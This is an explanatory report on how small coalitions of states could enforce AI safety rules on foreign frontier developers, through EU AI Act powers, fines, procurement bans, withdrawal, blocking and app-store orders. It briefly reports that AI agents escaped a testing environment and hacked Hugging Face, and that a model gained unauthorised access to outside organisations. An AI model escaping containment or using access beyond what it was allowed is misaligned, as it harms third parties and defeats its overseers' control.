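# How a small group of outside states could jointly enforce AI safety rules on foreign developers

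## Who are the outside states, and which rules could they enforce?

Joint enforcement of AI safety rules by outside states is a proposal for a few governments to agree on the same requirements for the most capable AI models and act together against foreign companies that break them. No group of governments has done this yet. The idea is a response to the fact that companies in the United States and China train most of the leading models, while people nearly everywhere use those models and can be harmed by them.

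Some of the harm happens before a product goes on sale. In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Anthropic and Meta made similar disclosures about their own models, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. That autumn, the leaders of some twenty countries signed a call for control of such models. Six governments and ten companies signed a second text in Paris, and Canada proposed an international board. The European Union already had binding law for these models, backed by fines, while most other governments had guidance, draft bills and testing institutes.

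### Home states, outside states and enforcement

A developer's home state is where it has its headquarters and main operations, and its government could regulate the developer directly. The home state of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is the United States, and DeepSeek's is China. An outside state is any other state where customers use the developer's models or where those models cause harm. The label depends on the developer, so the United States is an outside state to DeepSeek. Enforcement is harder for countries such as Norway and Kenya, which are outside states to every frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability) and lack the means of pressure that the United States and China have. Here, a coalition is a small group of such countries that agree to enforce the same safety rules together.

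A government enforces a rule when it imposes a consequence for a breach, such as a fine or a ban on sale. Before that, it has to write the rule and detect the breach. A state can be good at one of these steps and have no means to take the next. Britain's AI Security Institute has a strong claim to technical expertise and tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. But it has no statutory mandate, it tests the models that companies choose to submit, and it cannot compel a company to change a model that does badly.

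That description of the British institute comes from Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, the most detailed survey so far of what outside states have written into their rules. The survey calls these states "AI middle-powers", meaning jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have influence as markets, as regional rule-makers or in international negotiations. Each must govern models made elsewhere by companies it "cannot license or tax". To decide which states host a frontier developer, the researchers took a threshold from Californian law, training with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and applied it to published estimates as of 30 July 2026. France (home of Mistral AI) and Canada (home of Cohere) narrowly counted as outside states. A larger training run by either company could make its country a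 home state.

An outside state's inability to license training matters because training largely fixes what a model can do, and every product built on the model inherits those abilities. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce it, but someone may produce it wherever the model is available. A home state could require a permit for the training run, send inspectors to the site and stop the work. An outside state has no authority over that site and encounters the model after the developer has made the main decisions.

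### What outside states hold instead

Customers are the most common source of leverage. Any state can set requirements for AI sold in its territory, and a government that buys AI services can put requirements into its own contracts without passing a law. For example, Japan's 2026 procurement guideline for generative AI requires testing before release and again after a major model update, but it applies only to companies that sell to the government.

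If a company ignores a fine, a state's courts can act against its local offices, staff and bank accounts. They have much less to act against if the developer serves the country only over the internet. A state also has power over data centres on its territory because it controls permits for the building and its power supply, even where the computers inside serve customers abroad.

A few states are home to companies in the AI developers' supply chain. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips used to train AI, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing such chips. Kenya, by contrast, could deny developers access to its customers but has no chips to withhold.

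Expertise is more common than any of these except customers. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions in the Schwab survey have a body that evaluates AI models. Singapore's AI Safety Institute helps develop evaluation tools and common practices, and OpenAI pointed to its work in an article on safety standards, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. Of the eleven bodies, only the EU's European AI Office can act on what it finds.

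The best argument for a coalition is that no single outside state has everything it would need to write a rule, check compliance and penalize a breach. The EU has a large market and the law to regulate it, Britain has one of the strongest testing institutes, and Taiwan and the Netherlands have the chip supply chain. Whether their combined leverage is enough to change what a developer does is disputed.

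### What the twenty jurisdictions have written down

A coalition would not have to start from nothing, because governments have already produced a good deal of text. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026 Schwab and colleagues searched statute databases, official gazettes and ministry guidance in nineteen states and the EU. They looked for provisions on general-purpose AI models, the EU term for models that can perform many different tasks and go into many different products, and they sorted what they found into four areas:

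- duties to assess large-scale risk to a sector or society
- evaluation of models and verification of claims about them
- prohibitions, with any machinery for detecting breaches
- duties to report serious incidents

Where a completed search turned up nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the four areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. The rest are in guidance, strategies and unpassed bills. Of the 101 instruments in the survey, 20 are binding, and 15 of those impose obligations without defining general-purpose AI, so a developer could dispute whether they cover its model.

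Evaluation is the area that matters most for frontier safety. The researchers counted 136 provisions, of which six are in binding law. Four of those six impose an evaluation duty, and two of the four apply to the company that built the model. These two are Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act. Including Korea seems inconsistent with the paper's abstract, according to which no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. The cautious reading is that the EU certainly has such a duty and Korea arguably does. Korea also has binding risk-assessment duties that cover developers, but its law names no catastrophic risk such as loss of control or help with biological weapons.

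The testing requirements are also weak. Ninety of the 136 provisions allow or require self-assessment, and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party. Most of the provisions name a kind of test but not the score at which a model fails. Testing for "human uplift", which measures how much a model improves a person's ability to do something, such as make a weapon, appears only twice.

Governments ban particular uses of AI nearly four times as often as they ban capabilities, so an authority usually has to wait for someone to misuse a system before it can act. Of 39 absolute bans, 27 have no mechanism for detecting a breach. States that worry about the same danger also describe it in incompatible ways. On loss of control, no two of these four documents share a threshold: ethics principles in the United Arab Emirates rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people, an assessment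 framework in New South Wales calls for a working kill switch and limits on self-replication, Indian guidelines require human approval for critical actions, and the EU's code of practice obliges a developer not to proceed.

The sample is not random, so the 22 percent figure describes only these twenty jurisdictions. A count of provisions measures how much text a government has produced, and one strong article can outweigh thirty weak ones. The researchers acknowledge that they built their categories partly from the EU AI Act, which helps the EU get a full score. They also studied texts rather than conduct, which may understate the pressure in some countries. A Japanese expert told them that companies there take ministry guidance to mean "obey", though a company in California may not interpret it that way.

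Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have all drafted bills that would require evaluations, but none has become law, and that is unlikely to change quickly. Chile's bill has been before its legislature since 2024, and the two Chilean experts the researchers consulted expected it to go no further in its present form.

### The Call for Control

The obvious alternative to such patchy national laws is an international agreement. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, sought one on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments for common standards,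 shared reporting of serious incidents, and access to expertise and trusted evaluation for countries in every region. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

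Twenty-two leaders signed at launch, from twenty countries and the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the count as 21 countries a day later. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the launch list. President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

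The Call contains nothing that anyone could enforce. According to Hindustan Times (2026), it is not binding, creates no agency, specifies no technical thresholds and sets up no mandatory testing regime. The signatories do demand mandatory testing, but they address the demand to companies, and a company can drop its own protocol whenever it wants. The leaders could have promised to pass testing laws at home, but they did not.

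Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He says the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing European law and existing laws against computer hacking. He has a point about those two, but his proposal helps the other signatories much less, because most of those in the Schwab survey have no binding rules for developers that they could enforce. South Africa had no rules on general-purpose AI when it signed the Call, having withdrawn its draft national policy in April.

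### The Paris call

Seven weeks later the French president, Emmanuel Macron, convened about fifty participants, many by video, and on 9 November 2026 some of them, this time including companies, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the list of signatories from the Canadian prime minister's office: the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, four civil-society organisations, and the heads of Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

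The promises are more specific than those in the Call. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers of advanced models promised to publish their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks, help qualified independent experts evaluate them, create ways to interrupt their operation, and strengthen internal oversight. Governments and developers agreed to build a common evaluation framework covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and to put the non-sensitive results in a public repository. Governments also plan to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers, and promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders.

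The important absences again include the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta, none of which signed, according to BetaKit. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part but did not join the six signatories. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* adds that the list of participants included no official EU representative, though the EU is the one outside authority with clear powers over frontier developers. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which is hard to reconcile with a single shared rule.

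Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's communiqué contains no timetable and no system of sanctions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's signatures are still useful because they give outsiders a public standard for judging the companies' conduct. A signatory that falls short of it risks embarrassment, a risk that Google and Meta do not face.

Five states signed both texts: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. They are the closest the autumn's diplomacy came to producing a core group. But across ten jurisdictions in the Schwab survey, willingness to sign was only loosely related to having binding law.

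| Jurisdiction | Binding duty on model developers to evaluate | Call for Control, at launch | Paris call, at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | Commission president signed | Not among the participants |
| France | Through EU law | Did not sign | Signed |
| Germany | Through EU law | Signed | Did not sign |
| South Korea | Arguable | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Canada | No | Signed | Signed |
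| United Kingdom | No | Did not sign | Took part, did not sign |
| Japan | No | Did not sign | Took part, did not sign |
| Singapore | No | Signed | Did not sign |
| Kenya | Draft bill only | Signed | Did not sign |
| South Africa | No | Signed | Did not sign |

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Neither declaration set up a body to do the work. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called for a global "technology stability" body in an interview with Bloomberg in mid-September 2026, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). His model for it is the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations about it. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the plan with his G7 counterparts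 on 22 September and said the new body would evaluate AI models before release to check that they are "aligned" with what they are supposed to do.

An AI board modelled on the Financial Stability Board could not enforce safety rules by itself. The Financial Stability Board cannot order a bank to do anything. Its members agree on a recommendation and then apply it at home, through regulators that can already license and punish banks on their territory. An AI board could give outside states a common test and a common way to interpret the results, which they now lack. But it would need developers' goodwill or its members' laws to get a model before release, and it could act on a bad result only through those laws. Canada has no such law. An expert the Schwab team interviewed there did not expect a general one, and said the country's voluntary code carries little weight because the major frontier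 developers have not signed it.

In November, three European organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to back the proposed board and enforce the AI Act in full (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 3 December, Solomon called the need for a board "more urgent" but did not directly answer when reporters asked whether it was certain to be created (Global News, 2026, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*).

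### What a shared rule needs before anyone can enforce it

An enforceable rule needs at least a defined duty, a named party that owes it, a test for breach, and a consequence. The Paris call's promise to set up mechanisms for interrupting AI systems is a good promise to check against these requirements, since few people would object to it and it bears directly on loss of control.

The duty is vague. A developer might satisfy it with a switch that cuts off public access to a model while copies keep running inside the company. Such a switch would not stop agents like those that broke into Hugging Face, which were being tested and were not on sale. A usable version would specify which copies the developer must be able to stop, and how quickly.

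A rule must also specify who has to comply. "Developers of advanced models" doesn't settle which models count as advanced or which company in a corporate group is responsible. The EU AI Act sets a threshold that a developer can check in advance. It presumes that a model carries systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Other definitions are often less precise. Of the 52 that Schwab and colleagues collected, half describe a model and four describe a system in the EU's sense, a finished product with a model inside it. Many of the rest leave it unclear whether the company that trained the model or the business that deployed it must comply.

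The assessment framework that New South Wales applies to its own government agencies already contains something close to a test for breach, a question about whether a system can be shut down without resisting. Only four provisions in the survey contain tests of this kind, three in that framework and one in India's guidelines, and neither document places a binding duty on frontier developers. A coalition could adopt the question, but it would have to add a pass mark and decide who runs the test, because a developer that grades itself will seldom report a failure.

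The consequence for breaking a rule has to come from something the members control: permission to sell, a government contract, an asset within reach of a court, or a shipment of chips. A joint declaration cannot supply it. The consequence also has to be the same, or nearly the same, across the coalition, or a developer will choose to deal with the most lenient member. Among the twenty jurisdictions in the survey, only the EU has so far backed a developer's duty to assess its model with a penalty for failing to do so.

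## What can outside states do to a developer that breaks the rules?

An outside state's response to a breach can range from sending the developer written questions to ordering a model off its market. The harshest measures are not always the most effective against a foreign company. A large fine has little effect if the state can't collect it, whereas a ministry can stop buying a product even if the developer has no office in the country. A measure's effectiveness depends largely on who has to act. Some measures require action by the developer, such as handing over documents or paying. Others work through people and companies the state already has power over, such as its own officials, local internet providers or an app store with a local subsidiary.

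| Tool, from mild to severe | What it needs | Effect on a developer with no local assets |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | A duty to answer, and someone to receive the letter | Depends on the developer's willingness to reply |
| Evaluation | Access to the model and skilled testers | Testers can reach the public version only |
| Corrective order | Proof of a specific fault, and a threat behind the order | Weak without a credible ban |
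| Fine | Assets, or a foreign court willing to collect | Often none |
| Exclusion from public procurement | A government that buys AI | Full, but only on sales to government |
| Restriction or withdrawal | The developer's cooperation, or a way to cut off access | Strong if the developer wants the market |
| Network blocking | Orders to local internet providers | Real, though users can get round it |
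| Orders to app stores and cloud providers | Intermediaries with local business | Real, but the developer's own website stays up |

The EU AI Act provides for the first four and for withdrawal. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

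### An address inside the EU

Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, in writing, before putting a general-purpose model on the market there, so that regulators have someone in Europe to contact. The representative checks that the developer has drawn up the required technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and responds to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the Office why. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model carries systemic risk.

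The duty to appoint a representative in the EU gives the AI Office a contact and documents it can obtain, but no money to collect fines from. The representative can be a small specialist firm, and the Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on the developer. A developer that intends to ignore the Act can also refuse to appoint a representative.

### Information requests

Article 91 allows the European Commission to demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. According to Mondaq, each request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The AI Office usually begins less formally, with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, which the Commission calls a first tool of choice.

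The EU AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed requests to more than 30 companies, so the date Mondaq gives, 29 August, is too late. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) quotes a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, published that weekend, which may be the source of the later date.

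One set of questions, about security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. By number of recipients, the first use of the new powers was mostly about training data and copyright.

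It is unclear how binding the letters were. Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline a simple request but must answer one that the Commission makes by formal decision, and Mondaq describes the same distinction for some AI products under the AI Act. But Article 101 of the Act allows fines for failing to comply with an Article 91 request and makes no exception for simple requests. Companies that want to keep selling in Europe have little reason to refuse.

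In October Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the Office had begun enforcing the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, linked the requests to the attack on Hugging Face and to an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports a slightly different account that Virkkunen later gave to reporters in Lisbon. She said the earlier requests had asked about outside testing and monitoring in general, and the companies had answered. The Office did not send OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents, including how many there had been and which had happened in Europe, until Friday 6 November, more than three months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July.

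The next step may be a formal Commission investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI. On 4 December, ΚΥΠΕ's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that both companies were expected to face one, but this is not a Commission decision.

An investigation would also face a dispute over whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, so some lawyers conclude that it doesn't cover an accident during an internal test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who says that the Commission will not apply the rules to the testing phase itself, but that they do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. If the courts reject that reading,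 the AI Office could have very little power over the kind of incident that prompted its questions, even with broad powers over products.

An information request is easy to send, and OpenAI and Anthropic replied because they want to protect their business in Europe. But a local presence doesn't guarantee cooperation. Sorainen (2026) reports the Commission's preliminary view that Temu, a Chinese online retailer, failed to comply with several requests under a different EU law and did not cooperate properly with an inspection in Ireland. A developer with no office, staff or accounts in the EU has even less to fear from ignoring a request.

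### Evaluations and corrective orders

Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model if the developer's answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts and request access through an API (the interface through which other software uses a model) or other technical means, including source code. Refusing access is a separate ground for a fine.

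A useful evaluation needs people who can find dangerous abilities that the developer may have missed or played down. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a report by the organisation Pour Demain found the EU AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, Mätzler reports.

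If a developer refuses to cooperate, an evaluator can still open an ordinary account and test the version on sale. This may be enough to show that a chatbot gives out weapons instructions. But the evaluator cannot see the model without its safety filters, read the company's internal test results or examine its unreleased models. A customer account would not have given an evaluator access to the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

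The next step is a corrective order under Article 93, which lets the Commission ask a developer to take steps to comply, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding. The EU has accepted such commitments under its Digital Services Act, the law for large online platforms. In December 2026 it closed one case against Facebook and Instagram after Meta, their owner, promised among other things to make it easier to report illegal content, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*.

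The Commission has to identify a fault precisely enough for the developer to fix it and for someone else to check the repair. An order to "reduce cyber risk" would lead to years of argument. An order to keep test agents off the open internet would be easier to check, but the Commission may have no right to enter the laboratory where the tests are run. A developer with no assets in Europe can ignore either order unless it expects a ban to follow.

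### Fines, and the case of Clearview AI

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Commission has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

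The Commission's record with online platforms suggests that any fine will take time. It has supervised the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act since 2023 and made 20 preliminary findings of a breach. But inSüdthüringen reports that by December 2026 it had fined only three companies: AliExpress (€550 million), Temu (€200 million) and X (€120 million). The Commission says that its decisions have to survive in court and that it would rather improve services than collect money.

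All three companies want to do business in Europe. Clearview AI, an American company, has little to lose there by contrast. It copied billions of photographs of people from the internet and built a search engine that police forces use to identify faces. European data protection authorities found that it had processed people's biometric data without a legal basis, and several fined it.

| Regulator | Year | Fine | Later steps |
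|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | Fine came with orders to delete data and appoint an EU representative |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million | A tribunal overturned it in 2023; a higher tribunal revived the case in 2025 |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | Fine came with an order to delete data |
| France | 2022 | €20 million | A further €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order |
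| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million | Threat of up to €5.1 million more for continued breaches |

Clearview's fines in euros total €95.7 million, including the extra French penalty. None of the regulators had announced a payment by October 2025, when the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. Clearview's chief legal officer had called the Dutch decision unenforceable, saying the company had no place of business and no customers in the EU. Courts are generally reluctant to collect another state's penalties, so the regulators had little to seize.

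The regulators did have some success with Clearview's customers. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor for using the service unlawfully. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance—Part 2* that a state needs no foreign help to punish businesses that deploy AI on its territory, but that developers abroad are much harder to regulate. This pressure left Clearview without European customers, although the photographs of Europeans stayed in its database.

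American law achieved more. In 2022, Clearview settled a lawsuit under an Illinois biometric data law by agreeing not to sell access to its face database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. In 2025, a federal judge approved another settlement that gave the people affected a claim to 23 percent of the company's value. Both settlements affected a business that Clearview could not move beyond the reach of American courts, though they did not restore the privacy of people in Europe.

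The Dutch authority also tried to put pressure on Clearview's directors, saying it was examining whether they could be personally liable. The noyb complaint has a similar aim, since a manager facing criminal charges in Austria might have to avoid travelling to Europe. Targeting individuals could work on a company without local assets, but only if authorities can prove that a particular person was responsible and that person cares about visiting the states involved.

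Clearview is close to the worst case for a regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in Dublin and many European customers, so the Commission could expect to collect a fine from them, though the fine might still be too small to change what they do. The Clearview fines are a better guide to what would happen with a developer that serves Europe only from abroad.

### Exclusion from public procurement

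A government can refuse to buy from a developer that breaks the rules, or buy only models that have passed a test. To do this, it needs a budget for AI and a clear instruction to the officials who spend it, regardless of what assets the developer has.

Outside states can bar their own agencies from using a developer's products, as several governments did with DeepSeek after its chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. In February, Australia ordered its federal departments to remove DeepSeek's products from their devices, citing security. Taiwan banned the service in government agencies, and several South Korean ministries blocked access to it. Because the chatbot was free, these bans restricted use more than purchases. They didn't require DeepSeek's cooperation and took effect within days.

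Excluding a developer from public contracts doesn't stop private customers from using its models. The ban would hurt a company that hopes to supply hospitals, armed forces and tax offices far more than one that earns most of its money from private subscriptions. It has to name the model as well as the company, because otherwise a ministry might buy the same model inside another supplier's software.

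### Restriction or withdrawal of a model

Article 93 also allows the Commission to ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Withdrawal is technically simple for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can refuse connections and accounts from the countries concerned.

Before the AI Act existed, Italy showed how this can work. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. Although OpenAI had only a representative in the EU and no office there, it closed ChatGPT to Italian users the next day.

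The Garante then set conditions for ChatGPT's return. OpenAI published more information about its use of personal data, gave Europeans a form to object to the use of their data for training, and added an age check for Italian users. ChatGPT was back on 28 April. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

The order against OpenAI by Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, is the best evidence that a single outside state can change the behavior of a developer with no local assets. The order threatened OpenAI's access to a growing market, and the company could satisfy the Garante in four weeks without retraining its model. Delaying a new model for months of safety testing would cost much more, so Italy's success with privacy notices does not show that it could have obtained such a delay.

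The ban also briefly disrupted work in Italy. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of software developers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. They also found that the use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions increased, which suggests that some Italians kept using ChatGPT.

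A withdrawal order from an outside state normally applies only within that state's borders. If Italy had kept its ban, OpenAI could have continued to train and sell the same model everywhere else. A developer's home state can take a model offline worldwide. Action by the US government did this to two of the most capable American models for 18 days in June 2026, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

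### LaForge and Orr's proposal for combined markets

In an October 2026 essay for Project Syndicate, Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr proposed that several countries jointly require companies to meet shared safety requirements before selling in their combined markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises the plan. The requirements would include testing before deployment and independent audits. The essay lists India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's member states as possible participants. Members would also share testing facilities and incident-reporting systems, and prepare common red lines for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

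A market access condition shifts the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer. Under the AI Act, a developer can release a model without the Commission's permission, and the Commission has to find a fault afterwards. Under LaForge and Orr's plan, the developer would have to show that it had passed the tests before gaining any customers in the member countries. Delay, which now mostly hurts the regulator, would then hurt the developer. A developer would also find the members' combined market harder to give up than Italy's alone.

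Il Foglio's *Le medie potenze possono salvare la governance dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) had already argued in February that states without leading AI companies had enough combined market weight to enforce standards. LaForge and Orr's proposal specifies the requirements in more detail, but it depends on laws that most of the proposed members lack. Of the five non-EU countries their essay names, only South Africa was on the launch list of the Call for Control.

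LaForge and Orr cite nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and climate policy as precedents for collective action. These show that governments can agree on common standards, but each government mostly applies them to activity on its own territory. Closing a market to foreign companies until they pass a test is different, and the members would need a way to keep out a developer that refused to take it.

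### Network blocking

If a developer will not withdraw its service, a state can order internet providers to block their customers' access to it. The providers can block lookups of the service's web address or traffic to its servers. Brazil's Supreme Court used this power against the social network X in 2024. The state needs a law that permits the order and providers that obey it, but not the developer's cooperation.

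Individuals can get around a block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country. Companies are less likely to build a product on a connection that breaks the law, so a block may reduce a developer's sales to businesses more than it reduces casual use. AI services often share servers with unrelated websites, so blocking those servers can cut off the other sites too. Local firms' software that relies on the model would also fail without warning.

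### Orders to app stores and cloud providers

App stores and cloud companies give a state more precise control. Apple and Google distribute most phone apps, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to other companies' models from their data centres. These companies have offices and income in many countries where a developer may have neither.

Three countries tried restrictions on DeepSeek in 2025, with different results. In late January Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores, but people could still use the website. The Garante had got ChatGPT switched off in a day, but it achieved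 only a partial restriction on DeepSeek. Italy still had some influence over the company, which later offered commitments to the country's competition authority in a separate case about its warnings that the chatbot can give false answers.

South Korea got further with DeepSeek, which appointed local agents in February, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law, and suspended new downloads on the regulator's recommendation. Existing users could still use the app, and the website stayed available. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The app returned to the stores in late April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

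In May, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to comply with the rules on sending data to China or withdraw its app. DeepSeek did neither, so in June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. The two companies had to review the report but could decide for themselves whether to remove the app, so a state that wants to be certain of removal needs the power to order it.

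The Commission took a similar route on 2 December 2026, the day an EU ban on AI tools for making non-consensual nude images took effect. It asked Apple's App Store, Google Play, Google Search and Meta how they were preventing the spread of such apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). These four services are probably larger and easier to find than the apps' makers.

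Removing an app does little if the model itself is dangerous. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable computers could run a copy. Microsoft and Amazon added R1 to their cloud services in the same week that Italy acted against the app. The Garante's complaint was about how DeepSeek handled personal data, so the cloud copies were a separate matter. A safety regulator would also have to order the cloud companies to remove the model, and it would need a law that let it do so, since Article 93 covers only the developer. Even then, the regulator could not recall the copies that people had already downloaded.

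## When will a developer comply rather than leave or defy the rules?

A developer that faces a coalition's rules can comply, leave the coalition's markets, or stay and break the rules. Each choice has a yearly cost, and a company that cares only about profit will pick the cheapest. Real companies care about other things too, but comparing these costs gives a rough idea of how large a coalition's market must be before its threats outweigh the cost of complying.

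### The cost of each choice

A developer's yearly cost of complying, C, includes what it spends on testers, auditors and paperwork, plus the profit it loses if it releases a model later or removes a dangerous ability that customers would have paid for.

A developer that leaves loses M, the yearly profit it makes from customers in the coalition's markets. M is profit rather than revenue because the developer also stops paying for the computers that serve those customers.

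Breaking the rules costs a developer nothing unless the coalition finds out and acts. Let p be the chance of this in a given year, which depends mainly on how much the coalition's regulators can learn about a foreign company. A developer that is caught pays a fine, F, which the EU AI Act caps at 3 percent of worldwide turnover for a large developer. If the coalition also excludes it, the developer loses the value of the coalition's market, M. Defiance then costs p(F + M) on average. The developer complies when the cost of compliance, C, is smaller than both M, which it would lose by leaving, and p(F + M).

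### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer has worldwide revenue of $60 billion, earns 25 percent of it in the coalition's markets and keeps 40 percent of revenue as profit. Its profit from those markets, M, is therefore $6 billion (60 × 0.25 × 0.4). The fine, F, is 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or $1.8 billion, and p is 0.3.

| Yearly cost to the developer (invented figures) | Rule that costs $1bn to meet | Rule that costs $3bn to meet |
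|---|---|---|
| Comply: C | $1bn | $3bn |
| Leave: M | $6bn | $6bn |
| Defy, with a fine as the only penalty: pF | $0.54bn | $0.54bn |
| Defy, with a fine and exclusion: p(F + M) | $2.34bn | $2.34bn |
| Cheapest choice if exclusion is a real threat | Comply | Defy |

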